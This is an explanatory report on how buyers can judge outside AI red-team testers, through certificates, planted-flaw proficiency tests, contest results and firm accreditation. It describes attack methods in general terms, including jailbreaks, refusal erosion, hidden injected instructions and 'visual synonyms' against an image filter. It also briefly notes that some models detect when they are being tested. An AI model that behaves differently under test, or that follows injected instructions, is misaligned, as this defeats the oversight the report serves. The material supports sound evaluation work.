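# Checking the Skills of Outside AI Red-Team Testers and the Disclosure of Their Methods

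## What outside red-team testers do and why their skill is hard to judge

AI red teaming means attacking or misusing an AI system, with permission, to find out how it fails. Developers of large AI models do some of this work with their own staff and hire outsiders for the rest. Businesses that offer AI products to customers also commission these tests, and several governments have institutes that run them. An outside tester is a person or firm from outside the company that built or deployed the system. Whoever commissions the work relies on the tester's skill but usually has no good way to measure it.

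*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that similarly defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weaknesses. Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, a broader term for any structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Another kind is a benchmark, which is a fixed list of tasks that produces a score. Red teams can change their questions as they learn about the system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as their main advantage over benchmarks.

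A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find security flaws. Penetration testing is older than AI red teaming and overlaps with it. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists conventional penetration testing separately from testing whether the AI model can withstand attack.

### Attacking a model and attacking ordinary software

A penetration tester who opens a locked customer database has clearly succeeded, and the same steps will usually work again the next day. The results of attacks on language models are often open to dispute and hard to reproduce. The same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a forbidden answer on the next, because the model chooses its words partly by chance and developers keep updating it. As a result, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with professional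 AI evaluators, nobody can run a test once and call the system verified. If an attack works one time in fifty, a tester who tries it three times has about a 94% chance of seeing only refusals.

Harm is also often a matter of judgement, so two competent testers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it contains a flaw. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps the client define "good" in every engagement, and that the definition can change completely when the same product is for under-18s instead of adults. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI faces a similar problem after testing, when its staff have to decide which outputs break an existing policy and, where no policy applies, whether to write one.

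Testers must also examine the long chains of decisions made by agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as booking travel or processing insurance claims. Shea Brown, head of the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that an outside auditor may have to test small components one at a time and then judge that the whole is probably safe. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how evaluators then have to work out how such a model would behave outside a test.

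Practitioners disagree about how much of this is new. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop held that year, where Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that secure development practices would remove about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Chowdhury took the other side, pointing to the difficulty of saying exactly what harm a probabilistic system does and by what mechanism. They may be talking about different parts of the same product. A chatbot sits inside ordinary software, and a conventional penetration tester can find the security flaws there. Testing what users can prompt the model into doing is newer, and buyers have much less information to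 help them choose a tester for that work.

### One engagement from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a retailer plans to launch a customer-service assistant that is built on a language model and can look up orders and issue refunds. Before launch, the retailer hires an outside firm to attack the assistant.

The two sides first set the scope of the test, which includes the system version, the risks and the conditions it will cover. Ahmad and colleagues recommend tying each area of testing to a question of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The retailer might ask whether a dishonest customer could talk the assistant into a refund, or whether a curious one could extract a stranger's address. A risk that nobody raises at this point will probably go untested. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, use the example of a bank that hires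 a red team to show how the client's choice of tools also limits what testers can find. Lockpicks help the team test the building's locks, but they look suspicious on somebody who is trying to talk their way past the staff.

The retailer and the firm then agree a contract that authorises the attack and sets the fee, the deadline, the actions that are off limits and who may see the results. The retailer should also ask exactly how long the firm will keep its data. For the largest AI models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who share non-public information with assessors typically do so through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees.

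The testers now need access to the assistant, and the version they get affects what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions: an early model without safety measures, a model with some of them, a pre-release version with measures on both the model and the surrounding system, and the live product. Testing an early version can show what the model can do without safeguards, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. Testing the live product shows what users encounter, but they are already exposed to any flaws the testers find. Our retailer would do best with a nearly finished version whose refunds go to dummy accounts. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside testers of frontier models often got the final version shortly before release. It argues for much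 earlier access.

The attack itself can take many forms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists several:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training
- long conversations that wear down a refusal a little at a time
- edge cases where safety policies conflict or are unclear
- requests reworded until they no longer resemble the ones the model learned to refuse

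A tester might pose to the retailer's assistant as a distressed customer, then as a store manager, and then paste in a forged returns policy with instructions for the assistant hidden in it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. Of the 228, 190 described automated approaches, in which software, usually another AI model, writes the attacks.

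Someone then has to score the results, commonly by attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of targeted behaviours for which some attempt works. If the testers make 200 attempts to produce 20 forbidden behaviours, and ten attempts succeed on ten different behaviours, the rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of behaviours. Firms often use an AI model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on the use of these rates, recommends reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, since differences in its error rates can bias a comparison. It also points out that much red teaming is meant to produce an example that proves a failure is possible, rather than to measure a rate.

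The firm writes up its findings. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a finding at OpenAI usually includes the prompt and the output, the category of harm, a risk level on an agreed scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Whoever repairs the flaw needs more information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted developers, who said they needed the model, its version, the channel through which the tester reached it, and the location. Most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

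Repair may mean more training, a new filter, or a change outside the model, such as a rule that a human approves every refund above a certain sum. Ahmad and colleagues describe how outside testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got past its defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", words for things that only look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

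A retest should follow, using the original attacks and variations on them, because a filter that catches one wording can miss a paraphrase. Published accounts give less detail about this step. The last campaign step that Ahmad and colleagues list is turning the findings into automated evaluations, which OpenAI can easily rerun on later versions. For DALL-E 3, the company used its language model GPT-4 to expand the testers' prompts into a larger set, then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote them. This is a sensible way to catch old flaws that return, but it doesn't bring the original testers back to try new attacks on the repaired system.

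### Who does the testing, and on whose behalf

Security firms are the obvious choice, and they sell anything from consulting to automated testing platforms. Developers also recruit subject experts. For instance, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, supply many attempts from many kinds of people. Specialist evaluators, such as Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, do little besides study advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026 for a first phase of assessments from inside the company.

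Government institutes are the last group. Brundage and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, work together on the science of such testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

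Outside red-team testers have different skills. A biologist may recognise a dangerous protocol at once but not know how to get one from a model that refuses, while a practised jailbreaker may extract plausible chemistry without knowing whether it would work. The Frontier Model Forum says people with both kinds of knowledge are scarce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, concludes that no commercial red team can fully imitate how the best-resourced nation-states would attack AI companies themselves, for example by stealing a model.

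Who a tester works for also matters. In first-party testing, a company tests its own system. In second-party testing, it chooses and contracts outsiders to do so. In third-party testing, the outsiders are independent of the company. In practice, people use these terms much more loosely. OpenAI applies "third-party" to independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts, but where it picks and contracts the partner, the work is second-party testing. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, speaking to Fathom, called audit firms the second party and placed above them the accreditors who check that everyone follows the rules. A buyer who reads "third-party tested" on a product page therefore needs to find out who hired the testers.

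Certification and accreditation are also easy to confuse. Certification is a formal statement that a person, product or process meets a stated standard, such as the UL safety mark on a toaster. Accreditation is a formal statement by a recognised body that an organisation, such as the laboratory that tests the toaster, is competent to do a defined kind of testing or certifying. A personal certificate shows that a tester has met a particular standard, which may not have required breaking into a system, and it tells the buyer little about the firm that sends the tester.

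### What a clean report is worth

When a tester reports a flaw, the buyer can usually check it by repeating the attack, several times if necessary. When a tester reports no serious flaws, the buyer has no attack to repeat and cannot tell from the report whether the system is safe or the tester was not skilled enough to find its flaws.

Brown told Fathom that he sympathises with buyers, who "can't really tell who's legitimate" or which firms can do the job. Large developers have the same problem. Stanford HAI reports that Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, told the 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, or in what areas. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists signs of good and bad vendors. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*,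 strong vendors produce reproducible attacks over many turns of conversation and custom tests that turn up novel findings, while weak vendors pass off stock jailbreak libraries as original work. These signs help buyers choose a firm, but the most telling one is a record of novel findings, and a report that found no problems has no findings to judge.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the tester's skill matters. Suppose a strong tester and a weak one each examine 200 systems, 100 of which have a serious flaw. The strong tester finds such a flaw 90% of the time, the weak one finds it 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms.

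| | Strong tester | Weak tester |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems caught | 90 | 30 |
| Flawed systems missed | 10 | 70 |
| Sound systems passed | 100 | 100 |
| Clean reports in total | 110 | 170 |
| Chance that a flaw remains after a clean report | 10 in 110, about 9% | 70 in 170, about 41% |

If *p* is the prior chance of a flaw and *d* is the chance that the tester finds it, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. A clean report from the strong tester lowers the buyer's estimate of a flaw from 50% to 9%, while one from the weak tester lowers it only to 41%, a reduction hardly worth paying for.

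If the buyer cannot tell which tester did the work and thinks both equally likely, the chance of a remaining flaw after a clean report is about 29%, three times the chance after a clean report from the strong tester. A clean report is also slight evidence that the tester is weak. Weak testers return clean reports 85% of the time and strong ones 55%, so the chance that the buyer hired the weak one rises from 50% to about 61%. It would take seven weak testers, each missing flaws independently of the others, to match one strong tester, and firms that run the same stock prompts will tend to miss the same flaws.

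The chance that a serious flaw remains after a clean report also depends on how likely one was before testing. Ellis told the workshop that vulnerabilities are unavoidable in any system. If the prior chance of a serious flaw is 90% instead of 50%, the chance that one remains is 47% after a clean report from the strong tester and 86% after one from the weak tester. Real testers also raise false alarms, especially where harm is a matter of judgement, so a reported flaw is weaker evidence in practice than in the example.

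In practice, a tester's detection rate is not fixed, unlike in the example. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks against five models, keeping the attacker and attack method the same and changing only the written instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target harm both produced higher success rates than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The attacker was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how far human testers would respond in the same way. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a firm's past performance will carry over to a job with different instructions. For some risks, there are also no known correct answers against which to check a tester's findings. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are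 no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

A buyer with a clean report would therefore want to know the tester's skill, working conditions, independence and method. Skill and conditions (including access, time and instructions) together determine how likely the tester is to find an existing flaw. Independence affects whether the tester reports a flaw once it is found, since a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften bad news, and a reader cannot tell an omitted finding from a missed one. The method covers what the testers tried, how many times they tried it and how they decided what counted as a failure. Without this information, the buyer cannot tell whether "no serious flaws" followed two weeks of original attacks or an afternoon with a stock list of prompts.

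## How an individual tester's skill can be measured

The most useful measure of a tester's skill is the detection rate, the share of a system's flaws that the tester finds. Paid work rarely reveals this rate because nobody knows how many flaws the system had. Buyers rely instead on exams, contest results, past work and academic degrees, each of which covers part of the job. *AI Integrity* (2026), which recommends government-led red-team exercises in the United States, notes that conventional security teams typically lack expertise in attacking machine-learning models, while specialists in such attacks may lack the skills of a state-backed intruder. It proposes separate exercises for the two groups because people with deep expertise in both areas are rare. A single score for "red-teaming skill" would combine at least these two abilities, and probably several more.

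### Written and practical exams

Current certificates range from a one-hour written exam to a day-long attack on a simulated company. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which sets exams for software testers, offers the *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)*. Among organisations that train security specialists, EC-Council offers the *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* and OffSec offers the AI Red Teamer certificate (OSAI).

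| | CT-AI, version 2.0 | COASP | OSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Machine-learning basics, quality measures for AI, testing of data, models and generative AI | Attacks on language models, data pipelines and AI applications, and checks on their defences | Attacks on AI components and ordinary machines in a simulated company network |
| Format | 40 multiple-choice questions | 70 questions, mostly multiple-choice | Practical attack and written report |
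| Time | 1 hour | 6 hours | 24 hours, then up to 24 more for the report |
| Pass mark | 29 of 44 points | 60% to 85%, depending on the version of the exam | 75 of 100 points |
| Background | ISTQB's Foundation Level certificate | Two years' security work or official training | OffSec advises solid security fundamentals |

A pass in CT-AI shows that a tester knows the vocabulary and standard methods of AI testing, such as how to calculate a model's performance. Candidates don't have to attack a system to earn it. ISTQB also recommends the certificate to project managers and IT directors who want a general understanding, and BCS, a British professional body, puts the minimum preparation for the previous version at about 15 hours. The certificate is reasonable evidence that a tester can plan a test and discuss it with the client's engineers, but it gives almost no indication of whether they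 can break into a system.

EC-Council describes COASP as hands-on, but *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, a course page from the training company Phoenix TS, lists 65 multiple-choice questions and only five performance-based ones. Those five may count for more of the score than their number suggests. EC-Council sets the pass mark for each version of the exam by the difficulty of its questions, which is fairer than a fixed mark. Its certification page gives the range of pass marks in the table, while its training page, also titled *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, gives 70% to 80%.

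The OSAI exam comes closest to actual red-team work. It has ten machines, eight of which carry points: 15 for each AI-focused machine, 10 for each conventional one and 5 for the server that controls access to the network. The points total 100, so five of the scored machines must be AI-focused and two conventional. A candidate who scores on only three of the AI-focused machines can reach at most 70 points, so nobody can pass on conventional hacking skill alone. The score also depends on the candidate's report, which OffSec requires to be detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack by copying and pasting. OffSec can award zero for a successful attack that is poorly documented.

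The remaining two machines have no deliberate flaws and carry no points, so a pass is little indication of how often a tester raises false alarms. OffSec also tells candidates only whether they passed or failed, so a score of 76 points looks the same as 100. Whether a break-in succeeded is a clear yes or no, but much AI red teaming requires a judgement about harm. None of the three issuers' exam pages gives evidence that people who pass go on to find more flaws than people who fail.

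### Tests on systems with planted flaws

Forensic laboratories measure their analysts more directly. In a proficiency test, the organiser prepares a sample whose answer it already knows, such as a fingerprint from a known finger, and compares the analyst's conclusion with that answer. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of test for people who evaluate AI systems. They would hide some tests in routine work so that evaluators cannot tell which cases are simulated. Organisers would follow ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency-testing schemes. A testing organisation's official designation would also depend on its staff holding current certificates. They write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet.

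A planted-flaw test for red teamers is therefore still only a design, but most of it can follow the forensic model. The organiser could copy the retailer's customer-service assistant, which looks up orders and issues refunds, and add flaws to the copy. One flaw might let the assistant exceed its refund limit under certain conditions, and another might expose another customer's address. Some parts of the system should stay free of flaws so that a tester can't score well by reporting everything. Every candidate would get the same system, instructions, tools and amount of time.

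The forensic method is harder to apply to language models, because a planted flaw may appear on one run and not on the next. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025), an analysis of an AI red-teaming contest, reports that an intended solution did not always work and that some teams solved the final task in a way its designers hadn't planned. The graders accepted any method that produced the forbidden outcome. The organiser of a proficiency test could do the same, and should also measure how often each flaw appears before using it. The system will also contain flaws that nobody planted, so the organiser should try to reproduce any report that doesn't match a planted flaw before calling it a false alarm.

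The scoring has four parts, and a buyer learns more from seeing them separately than from a combined mark:

- **Detection rate.** This is the number of planted flaws found, divided by the number planted.
- **False alarms.** If a tester files 25 reports, of which 14 match planted flaws, three turn out to be real flaws that nobody planted and eight fail to reproduce, the false-alarm share is 8 in 25, or 32%.
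- **Severity ranking.** The organiser ranks the flaws by seriousness in advance and compares the tester's order with its own. Fourteen flaws make 91 pairs. A tester who puts the more serious flaw first in 73 of them agrees with the organiser 80% of the time.
- **Write-up.** Somebody who was not there tries to reproduce each finding from the report alone, as OffSec's rules demand.

False alarms should be scored separately because their rate can vary widely among strong competitors. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. For most finalists, more than 80% of submitted flaws were valid, but for one the figure was only 61.8%. For repairs, most exceeded 75%, but two scored 31.7% and 23.3%. Bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks caused most of the shortfall. The contestants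 were machines, but a client has the same problem if a third of the findings in a human tester's report are wrong.

Hidden tests are harder to arrange for red teamers than for fingerprint analysts, because someone has to pose as a client and pay for a whole engagement. Any buyer can run a cheaper version by planting a few flaws in the test copy of its own system before the firm arrives, then checking which ones the firm reports. However, a buyer can learn very little about a tester's skill from only a few flaws.

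### Why twenty flaws are too few

Suppose an organiser plants 20 flaws. One tester finds 14 (70%) and another finds 11 (55%). Each result is a small sample of what the tester can do, and the Wilson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, shows how small. For *k* finds among *n* flaws, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

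The first tester's interval runs from about 48% to 85% and the second's from about 34% to 74%. These results don't show which tester is better. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, but a direct comparison leads to the same conclusion here. If two equally skilled testers each had a 62.5% chance of finding any given flaw, their totals would differ by three or more about 40% of the time. Comparing the lists flaw by flaw doesn't settle the ranking either. Even if the first tester found everything the second did plus three more, all three extra finds would go to the same tester by chance one time in four.

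With 200 flaws and the same detection rates, the intervals narrow to about 63% to 76% and 48% to 62%, and no longer overlap. An organiser would need about 160 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size by the usual statistical standard. That is far too many for one shop assistant, but the organiser could spread them over several systems or years. The flaws also have to differ from one another. Ten variants of one weakness count for little more than one flaw, since a tester who spots the first will probably spot the rest.

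Harder flaws help measure skill when they widen the gap between testers' scores. The contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box in September 2025, had too few hard tasks to separate its best players. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks, and the median among those 217 was ten. About 98% of the 217 solved the easiest task, so it separated almost nobody, and only 34% solved the hardest. Seventy-two players tied by solving every task, although some of them were surely better than others.

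If two testers found 13 and 3 of 20 well-chosen hard flaws, the intervals for their success rates would be about 43% to 82% and 5% to 36%. The organiser could then rank them without planting more flaws. Flaws that everybody finds or everybody misses don't help to rank testers. A pilot round with testers of mixed experience would show which flaws some people find and others miss.

Kalkar and colleagues stress that even a precise score can show only that a tester is able to apply a method properly, not that the method supports the conclusion. A tester may find every flaw planted in a shop's AI assistant and still have no valid way to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

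### Whether graders agree on what counts as harm

A proficiency test needs right answers, and experts may not agree on them for harmful text. The classic measurement of this agreement comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). Three reviewers read each of 1,000 attack transcripts and rated, on a five-point scale, how far the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. Agreement was measured with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 when the attacker's own rating was included as a fourth opinion. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker's rating raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues called this poor to fair agreement. They had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so a tighter rubric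 would probably have raised agreement.

Newer work still has ambiguous cases. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups made 82 attempts to draw harmful output from a model. Graders counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. That gap is wider than the one between the two testers in the planted-flaw example.

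AI judges agree with one another more often. *AutoRISE* (2026) compared three models from different companies on three sets of human-labelled examples and found that any two gave the same harmful-or-not verdict 90% to 95% of the time. That figure is raw agreement, which is higher than kappa because it includes agreement by chance. Two judges who each called 80% of outputs harmful at random would still agree 68% of the time. Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, so only a comparison with careful human verdicts can show whether their consensus is genuine. *AutoRISE* instead treats agreement among different companies' models as a sign that the consensus is genuine.

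The choice of grader can change who wins. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which both an automatic analysis tool and human annotators could credit attacks. The tool credited most of the *RedTWIZ* team's accepted attacks, and the human annotators gave the team no points against one defending model. The threshold for success also matters. In the human red teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an AI grader marked the answers that testers extracted, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer. A stricter threshold could have removed more successes from some testers than from others and changed their order.

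Organisers can avoid many disputed verdicts by choosing flaws with a checkable outcome, such as whether the assistant issued a refund. A test made up only of such flaws would favour people with a security background and would not measure the judgement that a buyer may need most. For disputed cases, an organiser could accept either verdict and mark the tester's reasoning.

### What competitions reveal about differences between testers

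Large contests provide the best data on how much red teamers differ, although the data mostly measure how much they produce. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 US crowd workers and collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 people. Statistical estimates of each worker's effectiveness showed that some were particularly good at drawing out harmful answers and others were not. Volume was a poor guide to quality. Most workers earned a fixed sum per five conversations, and some repeatedly reused the same template to finish faster.

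The contests have since grown. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. AI judges scored the entries, and government experts heard appeals. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded achievements including total successes, speed and being first to break a model, and a tester who excels at one of these may be ordinary at another.

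A successor contest gives a clearer view of individuals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, with 8,648 successes, or about 3%. Fifty people, 11% of the field, accounted for about 88% of the activity, whether measured by attempts, entries submitted for judging or successes. If largely the same fifty led each count, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and had more successes mainly because they tried more. Persistence is useful in a red teamer, but it differs from talent, and a buyer who pays by the day would want to know which of the two a ranking reflects.

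Other results from the same contest are clearer evidence of individual ability. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked across several models and at least three scenarios with minimal changes, and found five families of them. One person contributed every attack in the largest family, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three other people each contributed all the attacks in another family. Finding attacks like these is much more useful to a developer than repeatedly breaking one weak model.

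Which models a tester breaks matters as much as how many attacks succeed. Success rates in the contest ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least, and entrants chose which models to attack, although the organisers hid the names. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten one of the weaker models worked on the most resistant one. A fair ranking would therefore give more credit for breaking a more resistant model. It would also be based on repeated runs of each attack, since the organisers judged every entry only once and some winning attacks failed on a second run.

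Small gaps near the top of a leaderboard are weak evidence of a difference in skill. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), on a contest in attacking AI models for self-driving cars, gives scores of about 38 to 57 for the top 20 in the first phase, with 0.68 points between first and third place. In the second phase, the top 20 ranged from 37 to 77. The organisers then reviewed the teams' technical reports and disqualified two of the entries, which suggests that write-ups should be read before scores are trusted. Scores can also reflect things other than skill at finding flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, according to *SoK*, the stability of the teams' software explained most of the gap between finalists, and one team lost most of its points for repairs because of a single bug in the submission process.

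### Track records and subject credentials

A list of confirmed findings is the only one of these measures that comes from work for real clients, on live systems and under deadlines. But it doesn't show which flaws the tester missed, and ten serious flaws look the same on a CV whether they took two engagements to find or fifty. Buyers often have even less to go on. For the red teaming behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic asked applicants to describe themselves as newcomers, part-timers or full-time bug hunters. Most of the 405 people it invited reported earlier experience of getting round models' safeguards. If applicants are honest, self-description at least separates beginners from people who do this for a living.

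A buyer who hires two testers for the same system can estimate what share of its flaws each one found, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose tester A finds ten flaws, tester B finds eight, and four appear on both lists. A found half of the flaws that B found, so A's detection rate is probably around 50%, and by the same reasoning B's is around 40%. The system would then have about 20 flaws, of which the two testers together found 14. The estimate assumes that the testers worked independently and that all flaws were equally easy to find. If both began with the same stock prompts, or if some flaws were obvious, the overlap would be too large and both testers would look better than they are. The estimate is also rough with numbers this small, but the only added cost is the second tester's fee.

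A doctorate in biology or chemistry is evidence of a different ability, judging whether an answer is correct and dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues found that they needed this ability because some of their crowd workers had asked the model for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers could not be sure that those workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense. The degree is no evidence of skill at attacking models, and it does not show that its holder can grade consistently. An organiser could check the grading with a small proficiency test in which the expert marks answers that other specialists have already verified.

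Degrees also miss knowledge that no certificate covers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, and that most testing is still in English. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can point out failures that expert red teamers do not anticipate, for example across cultures and languages. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal to include people with disabilities in red teams that test for accessibility. For such work, a buyer should probably ask about a tester's life experience as well as qualifications, and judge the team as a whole rather than each member.

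### How quickly the evidence ages

Certificates last much longer than the models people earn them on. The first version of CT-AI dates from October 2021, when ISTQB released *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Accreditation Guidelines* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021). ChatGPT came out more than a year later. Version 2.0 has dedicated material on generative AI, but the older certificates remain valid without a new exam, according to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*. Candidates can still take the old version in English until April 2027. A buyer who sees "CT-AI" on a CV should ask which version it is.

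Everyone who passes OffSec's exam receives two titles, OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which lapses after three years unless the holder completes further training. Three years is a long time in this field. Dziemian and colleagues aim to refresh their contest every quarter because fixed collections of attacks soon become obsolete. Some knowledge stays useful for longer, since two of the most effective approaches in their contest were ones that researchers had discussed widely for years. Skill at setting a scope, reproducing a finding and writing it up should last longer still. A sensible scheme would retest attack skills about once a year and the other skills less often.

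AI tools are also changing which skills a test should measure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, explains that the number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built software to extend its members' judgement and creativity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* still regards manual work as critical for discovering new kinds of attack. If both are right, writing a hundred variations of a prompt is becoming a less valuable skill, and it matters more that a tester can decide what to attack, notice an odd result and check an AI judge's verdict. OffSec designed its exam for candidates who work with AI. It strongly encourages them to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will find the exam extremely challenging.

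*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that in one 2025 security contest, 17 teams that kept a human in the loop solved an average of 2.7 tasks, two that relied on autonomous AI agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined the approaches averaged 7.7. The last two groups had only five teams between them, so the difference may be due more to who was on those teams than to how they worked.

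Contest results are harder to interpret for the same reason. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) examines security contests in which players break into systems to find hidden text. By mid-2026, AI models could solve most of the standard tasks even in binary exploitation (attacks on compiled programs), the category that took them longest to reach this level. A high rank in a recent online contest may therefore reflect the player's AI model. Before a planted-flaw test, an organiser can run a current AI agent on the system and note which flaws it finds. The tester's results on the flaws the agent missed will then show what a human adds.

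## How testing firms are accredited

A buyer usually hires a firm, and the firm decides which of its people do the work. The buyer therefore needs to know how the firm chooses staff, plans a test, checks its reports and protects client data. An accreditation body examines these things so that each buyer doesn't have to. Penetration testers have had such schemes for years, but schemes for AI testers are new. CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, opened one in August 2026, and Singapore accredited its first five firms that October.

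### From application to withdrawal

Accreditors can be public or industry bodies. The UK government appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to assess the competence and impartiality of organisations that test, inspect or certify. CREST is an industry body with member companies around the world.

CREST follows the usual steps to accredit testing firms. According to its *Our Accreditation Standards*, every applicant must meet general company requirements and a separate standard for each service it wants accredited, such as penetration testing. The firm pays a non-refundable fee and submits evidence of how it works, with client details removed. CREST's staff review the application within six weeks, according to its *Membership FAQs*. A firm that falls short can resubmit once without paying again, and a rejected firm can appeal to a committee whose members it and CREST agree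 on beforehand.

CREST membership lasts 12 months. To renew it, a firm pays a subscription and confirms that it still complies. CREST also reassesses firms periodically. In earlier guidance for applicants, CREST reserved the right to audit a firm on site and said that breaching its code of conduct could lead to removal from the register. If a client complains, CREST compares what the firm did with the policies and procedures in the firm's application.

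An accreditation covers only the service named in it, which can confuse buyers. In November 2025, the British standards and certification company BSI announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI (BSI, 2025). This accreditation shows that BSI can audit an organisation's procedures for managing AI, but not that its auditors can jailbreak a chatbot. The organisations BSI certifies may never have tried to jailbreak one.

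### What CHECK asks of penetration testers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme for penetration-testing companies and a useful precedent for AI. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard*, version 1.1 (NCSC, 2024), sets rules for the company, its testing method and its reports.

The company must name people who are responsible for the overall service, its technical quality and each test. It must also hold a current Cyber Essentials Plus security certificate for the systems that hold its client information. Every tester needs security clearance and a title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders need the "Principal" title and other members need "Practitioner". Until November 2024, NCSC relied on a list of approved exams instead. Under CHECK, NCSC can therefore leave much of the judgement about individual skill to an established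 profession. AI red teaming has no equivalent titles, so an accreditor has to judge the testers itself or rely on existing exams for individuals and contest records.

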